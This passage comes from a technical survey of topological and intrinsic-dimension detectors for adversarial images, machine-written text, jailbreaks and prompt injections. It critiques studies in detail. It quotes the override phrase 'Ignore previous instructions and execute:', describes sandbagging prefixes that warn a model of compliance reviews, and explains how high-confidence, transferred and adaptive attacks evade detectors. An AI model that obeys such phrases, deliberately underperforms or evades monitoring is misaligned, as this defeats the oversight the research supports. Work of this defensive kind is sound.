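| Input 2 to output 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

For input (2, 1), the edges of weight 4, 3 and 2 each join two components, and the edge of weight 0.5 closes a loop, so the tree's weights are 4, 3 and 2. For input (1, 2), the edges of weight 6 and 2 enter first. Either edge of weight 1 can then connect output 1, so the tree's weights are 6, 2 and 1.

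Lacombe and colleagues compare two trees by sorting each tree's weights, pairing them in order and taking the root mean square difference. Here the difference is √((2² + 1² + 1²)/3) = √2, about 1.41.

Doubling the first input to (4, 2) doubles its tree weights to 8, 6 and 4. In this layer, that moves the barcode by about 3.11, more than twice as far as swapping the input's two values does. The overall size of the activations is therefore a natural baseline for any such detector, and it can be computed without building a tree.

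### Activation graphs of images

The idea of using these graphs to detect attacks comes from *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (Gebhart and Schrater, 2017). They trained a small convolutional network on the MNIST handwritten digits. One of its layers has 25.7 million connections, so for each image they kept only the strongest 1% of edges in each layer. They then built a subgraph from the edges of the components that lasted longer than a cut-off λ. Unlike a barcode, the subgraph records which neurons are involved, so it can differ between two inputs that have the same barcode but activate different parts of the network.

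The test used nine adversarial versions of each of 50 digits, one for every wrong label, and 450 unaltered digits. The most accurate detector counts the edges in the subgraph and flags an image if the count is unusually high compared with clean training images. Adversarial images tended to have more edges in long-lasting components.

On attacks designed to produce high confidence in the wrong label, this detector caught all 450 adversarial images and wrongly flagged 14 clean ones, for an accuracy of 98.4% and a false positive rate of 3.1%. On low-confidence attacks, which changed the images about half as much, its accuracy was 96.9%.

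The 98.4% is the best of 22 reported settings, and the result depends heavily on λ. On the low-confidence attacks, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.05 cut the accuracy from 96.9% to 81.6%. Above 0.1, the clean images had no edges left to count. An operator would have to choose λ before seeing the attacks, so the published accuracy is probably optimistic. Gebhart and Schrater could not imagine how an attacker who knew about the method would defeat it, but they did not test any attacks designed to do so.

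Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the extra edges belong to the structure that clean images of the target class activate. If an attack makes a network classify a sneaker as a sandal, for example, the extra edges might be ones that real sandals activate. They compared the edges that appeared only after the attack with the subgraphs of clean images from the target class and found a poor match. The attack seems to disturb the structure of the original image without building that of the target.

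Much of the original structure also survives. A classifier trained only on the subgraphs of clean images recovered the true class of 70% to 83% of adversarial images, all of which the network misclassified. A detector could therefore flag an image when the network and the subgraph classifier disagree, but it would raise many false alarms. On MNIST, one network was right on 97.6% of clean images and the subgraph classifier on 89.3%, so the two must disagree on at least 8% of them.

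Adversarial images had more edges than their originals in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the network, with the lowest rate on the CIFAR-10 network. But this comparison requires the original image, which a detector never sees. Gebhart and colleagues also found that, for most attacks, the distance between the barcodes of the original and adversarial images grew almost linearly with the size of the perturbation, so smaller perturbations should be harder to detect.

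Lacombe and colleagues show that there is a limit to how much any such barcode can change. The tree weights change by at most a constant times the change in the input, where the constant depends only on the network. An imperceptible perturbation can therefore produce a large signal only if that constant is large. It may well be large, since a network that tiny changes can fool must amplify them somewhere.

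Their score, Topological Uncertainty, compares an input with the training data. For each class and layer, they average the sorted tree weights over the training images. For a new input, they measure the distance at each layer between its sorted tree weights and the average for its predicted class. The score is the mean of these distances across layers. Computing it requires no adversarial examples or retraining of the network.

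The main experiments test unfamiliar and corrupted inputs, not attacks. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the topological score had an AUROC of 0.95 for recognising handwritten digits as unfamiliar, 0.66 for photographs of house numbers and 0.57 for textures. The baseline, the network's confidence in its prediction, had AUROCs of 0.58, 0.28 and 0.33. An AUROC of 0.28 means the network was usually more confident on the house numbers than on familiar images. Reversing the confidence score would give 0.72, higher than the topological score's 0.66, but nobody could know in advance to reverse it.

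### Edges that training barely changed

Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, suggest why attacks should leave a trace in the graph. Large networks have more connections than they need, and removing most of them after training often doesn't reduce accuracy. They suppose that the signal from a clean input travels along a small set of well-trained connections, while the signal from an adversarial input spreads over connections that training barely changed.

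To test this, they kept only the edges for which

|W(i, j)| − |W_init(i, j)|

falls in the lowest fraction q, where W_init is the connection's weight before training. They used q = 2.5% for a small MNIST network and 30% for a larger CIFAR-10 one. This choice depends only on the network, so every input has the same edges with different weights. Gebhart and Schrater did nearly the opposite, keeping whichever edges carried the strongest signal for each image.

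Edges again enter from strongest to weakest, but each neuron enters only with its first edge. A new component appears when an edge links two neurons that have no stronger edges, so the number of components can differ between inputs. On MNIST, adversarial images had more of these components, or 0-dimensional features, than clean images did, which matches the hypothesis.

Goibert and colleagues' detector compares whole barcodes, using a one-class classifier trained only on clean ones. They tested it against two geometric methods. One estimates local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which data vary around a point. The other uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from normal data relative to their usual variation. On images of house numbers under a standard attack, the barcode detector had an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.78 for local intrinsic dimension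 and 0.71 for Mahalanobis distance. It also did best on MNIST and on a set of clothing images, but only tied on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-100, the barcodes helped against one of three attacks. Against the other two, neither the barcodes nor local intrinsic dimension did much better than chance, even with settings tuned to each attack. The initial weights of the CIFAR-100 network were also unavailable, so edges had to be selected by small final weight instead, which is a weaker test of the paper's hypothesis.

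Two of their controls help show what the topology adds. The first gives the classifier the raw weights of the selected edges, with no persistent homology. It was competitive with the geometric methods on the small networks but fell behind on the larger ones. So the edge weights carry information, but the barcode seems to be a more useful summary of the edges. The second control uses only the number of points in the barcode, and it matched the full method in the two simplest settings but not on CIFAR-10. Neither control tests the effect of the overall size of the activations, which the toy example suggests could matter.

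Selecting barely trained edges also gave better detection on CIFAR-10 than selecting well-trained ones. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't establish that these connections cause the network's mistakes.

### From attention maps to distances

Attention maps give language models a graph whose vertices are tokens instead of neurons. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for these models, contains several attention heads. For each token i, a head computes a vector qᵢ, and for each token j a vector kⱼ, both of length d. The attention that i pays to j is

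wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where the sum runs over all the tokens that i can attend to. The weights from each token therefore add up to 1, and they determine how much information it takes from each of the others.

Two changes turn these weights into something like distances. Strong attention should mean a short distance, so one subtracts the weight from 1. Attention also has a direction, so one must combine wᵢⱼ and wⱼᵢ. A common choice is

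dᵢⱼ = 1 − max(wᵢⱼ, wⱼᵢ)

If the attention weights between two tokens are 0.7 in one direction and 0.2 in the other, their distance is 0.3. Using the average of the two weights would make the distance 0.55.

The results are not always true distances. Suppose tokens A and B each give 0.6 of their attention to C and none to each other, and C gives them less than that. Then A and B are each 0.4 from C but 1 from each other, which is more than the 0.8 total through C. The Vietoris–Rips construction still works because it needs only one number for each pair.

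Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, developed this approach to recognise machine-written text. They used BERT, a language model that reads text but doesn't write replies, and which has 144 attention heads. From each head's map they computed the number of components and loops at several thresholds, statistics of the bars, and the distance to typical attention patterns. A logistic regression on these features distinguished web text from imitations by the small version of GPT-2 with 87.7% accuracy. A linear classifier on BERT's summary activation reached 77.4%, and retraining all of BERT reached 88.7%.

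This is a rare case of topological features clearly beating something close to a linear probe, though the probe used one vector from the end of the network and the features came from every head. On product reviews and news, where half the texts were also machine-written, the topological features reached only 61.1% and 63.6%, and the other methods did no better.

One number did most of the work on the web text. The total length of the 0-bars alone gave 82% accuracy. For a text of n tokens, that total is

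(n − 1) − M

where M is the total attention weight on the maximum spanning tree. Human-written text tended to have shorter bars, because more of its attention fell on the tree. The formula also depends directly on n, so a longer text has a larger total unless its tree carries correspondingly more weight. Kushnareva and colleagues cut every text to at most 128 tokens, which removes much of this effect.

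When tested, the features retained information about sentence length and grammatical structure but lost most of the information about meaning. This is a drawback for detecting jailbreaks, because a harmful request and a harmless one can have the same length and grammar.

*Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* (Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons, 2023) applied the method to text unlike a model's usual input. Pollano and colleagues computed twelve numbers for each of BERT's attention heads and measured how far a new text lay from its nearest neighbours among politics and entertainment news. The AUROC for detecting film reviews was 0.94, compared with 0.68 using BERT's summary activation. The method worked poorly on news from another source and on business news from the same source. Film reviews are usually much longer than the headlines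 and abstracts in the reference set, so length may explain part of the high score on them. The paper credits Perez and Reinauer with proposing attention topology for detecting adversarial text.

### Adversarial prefixes in six small models

In *The Shape of Vulnerability*, an ACL student workshop paper, Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) looked for a signature of attacks in attention maps. They used BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ELECTRA-small, CodeBERT and DistilGPT2, all tiny by current standards. They made adversarial inputs by adding a prefix to the start of ordinary ones. To Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, they added sandbagging prefixes, such as a warning that high performance may trigger compliance reviews. To short programming tasks, they added code-injection prefixes, such as an order to ignore previous instructions.

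They averaged the attention weights over the heads, mostly in layer 6, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, and converted them to distances with the averaging rule. Their comparisons use 20 or 50 samples per condition. They report plots and average differences, but no accuracy or false positive rate for a detector.

With a sandbagging prefix, loops formed earlier and disappeared sooner. The number of loops present at one time peaked at a scale of about 0.011, compared with 0.013 for clean text, and the peak was higher. Code injection also gave more tightly clustered loops, though not always such short-lived ones. Tsai and colleagues call both changes "topological compression" and describe them as consistent with the result that Fay and colleagues found in activation clouds. For sandbagging, however, the directions are reversed:

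| | Activation clouds (Fay and colleagues) | Attention maps with a sandbagging prefix (Tsai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale at which loops form | Larger | Smaller |
| How long loops last | Longer | Shorter |
| Number of loops | Fewer in total | More at the peak |

The two results do not necessarily contradict each other, because a loop among the activations of 4,096 prompts has no obvious connection to a loop among the tokens of one prompt, and the distances are in different units. But the second result does not replicate the first, despite the shared name. A detector built on the activation-cloud signature would look for the wrong change in these attention maps.

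### What the prefix does by itself

Tsai and colleagues built each clean input by leaving the prefix off, so each adversarial input is longer than its clean counterpart. In one of their illustrations, "Ignore previous instructions and execute:" adds five words to a nine-word task. Another example gives the clean task a harmless prefix, "Write secure code for:", but they describe no such control in the experiment itself.

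Extra tokens give the graph more vertices and so more chances to form loops, which could explain the higher peak. The other two changes could both come from a change of scale, because shrinking every distance by 15% would move the peak from 0.013 to 0.011 and shorten every loop's lifetime by 15%.

Whether a longer prompt would shrink the distances depends on what the scale represents. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so they average 1/n in a prompt of n tokens. Under the stated formula, smaller weights mean distances closer to 1, so loops should form later. But the reported scales fit that formula poorly. A distance of 0.011 requires a rescaled weight of 0.989, close to the maximum, and every side of a loop would need such a weight.

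Values around 0.01 look more like attention weights, since the average weight in a 100-token prompt is 0.01 before rescaling. If the plots show weights, or something proportional to them, lengthening the prefix would by itself shift the loops in the reported direction, because making a prompt 18% longer lowers its average weight by 15%. This is only a possible explanation, since the rescaling could change the relationship, but it would be easy to check from the distance matrices.

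Wording could matter as well as length. Putting a formal warning before a casual review changes the text's grammar and punctuation. Kushnareva and colleagues found that attention topology responds to such surface features. Tsai and colleagues cite an analysis of 816 pairs of language features and topological features in RoBERTa. Only 14 pairs changed noticeably under sandbagging, and some of the largest changes involved readability and sentence length.

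It is also doubtful that the attacks worked. Five of the six models are encoders, which turn text into vectors and do not follow instructions or write answers, so they cannot respond to a warning about compliance reviews by deliberately underperforming. The sixth, DistilGPT2, can continue a text but was not trained to follow instructions. The paper gives no attack success rate and labels its example outputs as illustrative. The measured change therefore more likely reflects the added text than a successful attack.

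A better experiment would compare each adversarial prefix with a harmless one of the same length and style, in a model that the attack affects. It could also compare successful attacks with failed ones. If the loops differed only between adversarial and harmless prefixes, a detector might be responding only to the wording of the attack. A difference between successful and failed attacks would be better evidence that the topology reflects the model's response.

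### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no topological detector that scores single prompts for jailbreaks or injected instructions. The closest work is by Fay and colleagues. Their analysis of individual neurons produces a barcode for each input, but they tested it only on averages.

One possible reason is the amount of computation required. Tsai and colleagues report that their computation grows with the cube of the prompt's length, so a prompt ten times as long takes about a thousand times as much work. Components take much less computation than loops. Kushnareva and colleagues note that the work for 0-bars grows only in proportion to the number of edges, and that dropping the loop features reduced their accuracy only slightly.

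Other methods use attention more directly. Attention Tracker (Hung et al., 2025) measures whether certain heads shift their attention from the user's task to injected text. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tests it on AI agents and replaces its single threshold with a linear classifier. *AttentionDefense* (2025) classifies prompts by a small model's attention to its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. It reports results similar to those of much larger detectors, but any change to the system prompt requires new training data.

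These methods use information that a barcode discards. A barcode stays the same if we relabel the tokens, so it cannot distinguish strong attention to the user's request from equally strong attention to an injected command. Averaging over heads loses further detail. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that jailbreak prompts changed attention at particular instruction and control tokens rather than across the whole map. If that is typical, a detector that tracks those tokens has an advantage over one that measures the shape of the whole graph.

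## Local intrinsic dimension in image classifiers

Local intrinsic dimension (LID), which Goibert and colleagues used as a baseline for their barcodes, also gives each image a score. It estimates the number of independent directions in which the data vary around a point, using only the distances from that point to its nearest neighbours.

### From counting neighbours to a dimension

If points cover a flat sheet evenly, doubling the radius of a circle gives four times as many points inside it. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a ball gives eight times as many. In d dimensions, the number of points within radius r is proportional to r^d. Counts N₁ and N₂ within radii r₁ and r₂ therefore reveal the dimension:

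d = ln(N₂/N₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

For the solid block this gives ln 8 / ln 2 = 3.

The definition that Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, take from the mathematician Michael Houle replaces counts with probabilities. Let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of the point x. The LID at x is the limit of

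r · F′(r) / F(r)

as r shrinks to zero. If F(r) is a constant times r^d, this ratio is exactly d at every radius. Real data are rarely so even, so the LID need not be a whole number.

In practice we have only a sample, and the usual estimate comes from the k nearest neighbours of x. Write their distances as r₁ to r_k, from nearest to farthest. If F(r) is proportional to r^d, then −ln(r_i/r_k) has an average value of 1/d over the neighbours inside radius r_k. The maximum-likelihood estimate averages these logarithms and inverts the result:

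LID = −[(1/k) Σ ln(r_i/r_k)]^(−1)

Two cases with k = 4 show how it behaves:

| Neighbour distances | −ln(r_i/r₄) | Average | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.39, 0.69, 0.29, 0 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 3.4, 3.7, 3.9, 4 | 0.16, 0.08, 0.03, 0 | 0.066 | 15 |

The farthest neighbour is at distance 4 in both cases. In the second case, the other three neighbours are almost as far away, which is typical of high dimensions, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface.

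Multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves the LID unchanged, so the LID, unlike the mean 0-bar death, does not directly measure how far apart the points are.

The estimate is also noisy. With k = 20, its standard error is about 23% even if the data follow the power law exactly.

### Why a perturbed image should score high

Ma and colleagues assume the manifold hypothesis, under which a normal image's LID is roughly the dimension of the surface it lies on. An attack can change every pixel independently, so the perturbed image probably ends up just off the surface, in a region that extends in far more directions. Its neighbours then probably come from more than one surface, so together they span more dimensions than any one surface.

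A simpler mechanism would also raise the estimate. Suppose an image has neighbours on the surface at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an attack moves it a distance h at right angles to the surface. By Pythagoras, each distance r becomes √(r² + h²). The LID rises from 1.7 to 2.1 for h = 1 and to 5.9 for h = 4, because the move lengthens short distances proportionally more than long ones. The surrounding data have not changed, so the increase comes only from the image being farther from them.

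This example also shows that h must be comparable to the gaps between neighbours. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image by about 1.7, while two images of random noise are about 22.6 apart. Photographs are spaced differently, but an ordinary perturbation is probably too small to change the LID of the pixels much, so the network has to amplify it before the LID changes noticeably.

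Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for a proof that perturbation raises LID. They consider an original point a, its perturbed version b and a clean reference point c. Let s be the distance from a to b, let y be the distance from b to c, and let F(r) be the probability that a data point lies within r of b. If s is less than y and the data set is large enough, then

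ln(F(y)/F(s)) / ln(y/s + η) ≤ LID(b) ≤ ln(F(y)/F(s)) / ln(y/s − η)

where η is a small positive number. Without η, both bounds are the neighbour-counting formula with radii s and y.

The theorem doesn't by itself establish Weerasinghe and colleagues' conclusion that larger perturbations go with higher LID. A larger s shrinks the denominators, which pushes the bounds up, but it also raises F(s), which shrinks the numerator. If F(r) is proportional to r^d, the two effects cancel and the bounds stay close to d for every s. The conclusion therefore depends on how distances behave in real data.

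In their experiments, they moved 50 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the direction that most increased the training error. Both bounds and the estimated LID rose with the size of the move. However, the largest moves were 2.5 times the distance between the original image and the reference image, far beyond an imperceptible change, and the bounds became numerically unstable for very small moves.

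The theorem also assumes that F(r) is positive at every radius above zero, so clean data can occur arbitrarily close to the perturbed point b. If all clean data lay exactly on a surface and the attack moved the point off it, there would be no clean data within some distance of b, and the LID at b would not exist. The estimator would still return a number, but it would be based only on data beyond that distance.

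Detecting adversarial images with LID therefore depends on several assumptions. The attack must move the image off the surface, although Stutz and colleagues found adversarial images that stay on it. The displacement must be large compared with the gaps between neighbours at the layer the detector uses. Clean images must also have consistently lower LID, which is doubtful for unusual images because LID tends to be high for outliers of any kind.

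### The 2018 detector

Ma and colleagues built a detector that measures local intrinsic dimension (LID) at every layer. They divided the clean images into random batches of 100. For each image, they made an adversarial version and a noisy version, with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation. At each layer, they estimated the LID of all three versions from their k nearest neighbours among the clean images in the batch, with k = 20 or 30. They then trained a logistic regression on each image's LID values from all layers (26 values for the CIFAR-10 network) to separate adversarial images from clean and noisy ones.

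The noisy images are a control, because a detector that responded to any disturbance of the pixels would flag them too and do badly on this test.

The experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the house-number photographs, with five attacks. The fast gradient method changes the image in one step. Two iterative attacks take many small steps, one stopping as soon as the label changes and the other always taking 50. Another attack changes only the most influential pixels, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The last column gives CIFAR-10 results for a detector trained only on the one-step attack.

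| Attack | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-10, trained on one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 0.969 | 0.824 | 0.976 | 0.824 |
| Iterative, stops early | 0.996 | 0.825 | 0.876 | 0.823 |
| Iterative, 50 steps | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.916 |
| Influential pixels | 0.922 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.899 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.976 | 0.933 |

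LID beat two earlier measures, used separately or together, in all 15 pairings of data set and attack. One measure estimates how densely clean data surround an activation, and the other estimates how much the prediction varies when neurons are switched off at random. The transfer results were also encouraging, because an operator cannot know in advance which attack will come. Ma and colleagues did not compare LID with a linear probe on the same activations.

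In the CIFAR-10 network, LID was almost useless for detecting attacks in the convolutional layers. It became informative in the fully connected layers near the end and best separated attacked images from others at the final layer, which gives the class probabilities. This fits the idea that the network must amplify the perturbation before LID can detect it, but it also suggests that the score may not measure local dimension at all.

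A batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images has about 10 from each class, so any image's 20 nearest neighbours must include other classes. Late layers separate the classes into clusters. Suppose a clean image is at distance 1 from ten images of its own class and at distance 10 from the next ten, which gives it an LID of about 0.9. An image between clusters, with ten neighbours at distance 8 and ten at distance 10, has an LID of about 9. This tenfold difference shows only that the second image doesn't clearly belong to any class.

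This is compatible with Ma and colleagues' remark that a perturbed image has neighbours on several surfaces. It also implies that the LID should come back down when an attack pushes an image well inside the wrong class's cluster.

### High-confidence and transferred images

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested images that the network misclassifies with high confidence. The Carlini–Wagner attack controls this confidence with a parameter κ, the minimum margin by which the wrong class's score must exceed every other class's score. Ma and colleagues had used κ = 0, which gives images just past the boundary between classes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had already evaded the detector with high-confidence images, and Lu and colleagues asked whether training the detector on such images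 would fix the problem.

They used Ma and colleagues' networks and trained a separate detector for each value of κ, with examples from the same attack at the same setting. This favours the detector, because a real operator wouldn't know κ. They also trained a detector on all five values of κ together. The results for Carlini–Wagner images on CIFAR-10 were:

| κ | AUROC, trained on same κ | Share caught, trained on same κ | Share caught, trained on all κ |
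|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 89% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.94 | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 43% | 43% |
| 30 | 0.83 | 43% | 44% |
| 40 | 0.83 | 40% | 42% |

Training on a mixture did not help at high confidence and halved the share of attacks caught at κ = 0. Lu and colleagues call this surprising but do not explain it. The cluster picture may explain it. If low-confidence attacks raise the LID at late layers while high-confidence attacks return it to normal or below, a logistic regression cannot fit both, because it gives each layer's LID a single weight, either positive or negative.

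High confidence alone may not explain why the detector fails. Ma and colleagues' 50-step attack probably also goes well past the boundary, and LID detected it almost perfectly. That attack keeps changing the image after it has fooled the classifier, so it may overshoot the cluster and end up far from all normal images. The Carlini–Wagner attack instead looks for the smallest change that reaches the required confidence.

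Detection also depended on the type of attack. Lu and colleagues tried the elastic-net attack, which tends to concentrate its changes in fewer pixels. At κ = 0 on CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 43% or 65% of the attack's images, depending on the rule for selecting the final image, even when trained on the same attack.

The other experiment tested the detector on adversarial images made on one network and shown to another. The detector did poorly, but some of the low figures need careful interpretation. On CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, it flagged only 1% of transferred Carlini–Wagner images, but the second network classified 96% of these images correctly, so there were few successful attacks to detect.

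The failure is clearer on MNIST. With the elastic-net attack at κ = 40, 98% of the transferred images fooled the second network, and the detector flagged only 31%. About 68% of all images both fooled the network and escaped detection. On CIFAR-10 with the Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 40, only 16% of images fooled the network, but the detector missed roughly three-fifths of those.

These attackers weakened the detector considerably by changing only the confidence setting, the type of attack or the network used to make the images, without trying to keep the LID low.

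### Later detectors

*Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) describes multiLID, a method that uses each value of −ln(r_i/r_k) as a separate feature instead of averaging the values. With ten neighbours and eight layers, this gives 80 features instead of 8. A classifier can then tell a steady rise in distance from a sudden jump between two clusters, even if the average is the same. MultiLID was designed for adversarial images, but the paper applies it to images from diffusion models, so an unusual pattern of neighbour distances is not specific to attacks.

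In papers from 2025 and 2026, LID appears mostly as a baseline for newer detectors. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) repeats the transfer test on CIFAR-10 with a more modern network, ResNet-18. When trained on the one-step attack alone, LID was about 76% accurate on the attack it handled worst, compared with about 82% for Mahalanobis distance.

The literature review in *AEGIS* (2026) states that detectors based on LID or Mahalanobis distance often get worse on deeper networks and complex data. Results on large image–text models are more mixed. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested LID on CLIP and on ALBEF, which merges image and text into a joint representation. They trained a logistic regression on LID values from several layers, as Ma and colleagues had done, and used the same fixed attacks for training and testing.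 On one version of CLIP, the AUROC was at least 0.99 for all five image datasets, including ImageNet.

Attacks on ALBEF were harder to detect. On ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.92 for attacks on the image representation and 0.79 for attacks on the joint representation. To catch 95% of attacks on the joint representation, the detector would have to flag 68% of clean images.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also compared LID with plain distance, applying a single threshold to each image's average distance to its ten nearest clean neighbours. On CLIP, distance did as well as LID or slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.997 on ImageNet. Absolute distance was therefore enough on CLIP, although LID discards it. Distance failed on ALBEF's joint-representation attacks, with an AUROC of 0.52, but that comparison is uneven because LID also used the joint representation while distance used only the image encoder.

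Their LID estimate is also barely local. For CLIP, they used the 100 nearest neighbours in a batch of 128, so the estimate describes an image's position relative to most of the batch.

The near-perfect detection scores also depend on which attacks are used. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues made attacks that took the LID score into account, the AUROC on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, fell from 0.98 to 0.84 for one version of CLIP and from 0.99 to 0.32 for another. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) instead use an image's similarity to many general text prompts, and report that this works better than the geometric detectors they compared it with.

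In *GradID*, Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) measure the dimension of a different set of vectors. For each image, they compute the gradient of the network's loss, which describes how training on that image would change the weights. They report the opposite effect, with the gradients of adversarial images having a lower intrinsic dimension than those of clean ones. To score an image, they add its gradient to a set of clean gradients and check how much the estimated dimension changes. On CIFAR-10, this method detected 93% to 100% of adversarial images, depending on the attack.

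These figures are weak evidence of how well the method would work in practice. The method flags an image if its value falls below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of clean images, so it should flag about 20% of clean images. The loss also depends on the true label, which an operator does not have for a new image. In the last layer, the gradient is the activation multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, so it is close to zero for an image that the network classifies correctly with confidence and large for one it gets badly wrong. An operator who had the true label could find every successful attack by checking whether the prediction matched it.

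*Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) extends the use of LID from images to language model prompts.

### The dimension of what a network accepts

The rival explanation of adversarial images by Salvatore and colleagues, which they call "exponential misalignment", also rests on dimension, but on that of the whole region of image space that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this region the network's perceptual manifold. For a class c, it is the set of all possible images x for which

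p(c | x) > p₀

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c and p₀ is usually 0.9. The cat manifold, for example, contains everything that the network confidently calls a cat, whether or not it looks like one.

To sample from this set, they start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the probability of class c, stopping when it exceeds p₀. They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the principal directions:

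(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

The participation ratio equals m if the samples vary equally in m directions and not at all in the others. The two-nearest-neighbour method, much like LID, uses the ratio of each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest, but it combines the ratios of all samples into one estimate. The two methods can disagree on curved sets. For example, points on a circle have a participation ratio of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1.

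For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. It gives only a lower bound for the network because the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with dimension. Since volume also tends to grow exponentially with dimension, the network accepts vastly more images as cats than a person would.

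CLIP gave a similar result. Its participation ratio was above 135,000 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and about the same for a string of random letters. However, Salvatore and colleagues required an image-text similarity of 0.6, while real photographs typically reach about 0.3 with a simple description. Most real photographs of bedrooms would therefore fall outside CLIP's bedroom manifold under this definition.

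A simple model connects dimension to robustness. Place a d-dimensional ellipsoid at random in a D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Every direction that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance. With D = 3,072 and radii chosen to match a standard network, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The shorter the distance, the smaller the perturbation an attacker needs.

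Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. More robust networks had lower-dimensional manifolds, and random images were farther from those manifolds. Even the most robust networks had participation ratios of around 250, far above the 10 for photographs. In one of these networks, the deer, dog and horse manifolds had ratios of 80 to 140, and samples from them were recognisable. Samples from manifolds of much higher dimension looked like noise.

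The correlation does not show that high dimension causes fragility, since training a network to resist attacks could change both. A small enough change to any image inside the manifold also leaves the probability above p₀, so the set strictly has all 3,072 dimensions in every network. The reported dimension instead measures how evenly the samples spread, which depends on where sampling starts. Random noise already has a participation ratio of about 3,072, and in a standard network the search only needs to move the noise a short way, so the samples keep most of that spread. The reported dimension may therefore partly reflect how close noise is to the manifold, which would make the two correlations less independent than they look. That closeness is still evidence that the network gives far too many images a probability above p₀.

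Salvatore and colleagues compute this dimension for a network's whole class manifold, which can be 3,060-dimensional for cats, working in pixel space with images they synthesise. Ma and colleagues compute LID for one input at one layer, using the activations of clean images around that input. The manifold's dimension may help to explain why attacks are so easy to find, but it does not vary with the input, so it gives no score for deciding whether a particular image is adversarial.

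## Intrinsic dimension and curvature of prompts in language models

Each token in a prompt has an activation at every layer, so one long prompt supplies enough points to estimate the dimension of its token cloud. This dimension changes from prompt to prompt, whereas the dimension of a class manifold does not depend on which image the network is processing. Viswanathan and colleagues used this to build a detector that needs only one prompt. It measures the dimension of the token cloud at each layer of Llama 3 8B and passes these dimensions to a linear classifier. On three datasets of malicious and benign prompts, the classifier was 90% to 94% accurate.

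### One dimension for each layer

Their main estimator is GRIDE, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator. Like LID, it needs only the distances between near neighbours, but it combines all the tokens of a prompt into one number. For each token, it computes the ratio

μ = (distance to the fourth-nearest token) / (distance to the second-nearest token)

where the distances are between activations at the same layer. The higher the dimension, the closer this ratio is to 1. The fourth neighbour is typically about 50% farther away than the second in two dimensions, but only about 9% farther in ten.

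If the tokens around each point are evenly spread, the ratio has the probability density

f(μ) = 6d(μ^d − 1) / μ^(3d+1), for μ > 1

where d is the dimension. GRIDE multiplies these densities over all the tokens in the prompt and chooses the d that makes the product largest. Using the first and second neighbours instead gives the two-nearest-neighbour method that Salvatore and colleagues applied to images.

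The estimate is much less noisy than the LID of a single point. If the ratios were independent, its random error would be about 2% for 1,000 tokens and 7% for 100. Nearby tokens share neighbours, so the real error is probably larger. Viswanathan and colleagues also checked the assumption of even spacing and found that the density around a token stays roughly constant up to about its 20th neighbour. Two other estimators gave similar results.

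### Why shuffling has opposite effects on the two kinds of cloud

In Llama 3 8B, the dimension of a token cloud rises to a peak in the early to middle layers and then falls. When Viswanathan and colleagues split 1,024-token prompts into blocks and shuffled the blocks, the peak was higher for smaller blocks. They also replaced some of the words with random ones, without changing the word order. Replacing 10% of the words raised the dimension, and the rise levelled off once about half the words were random.

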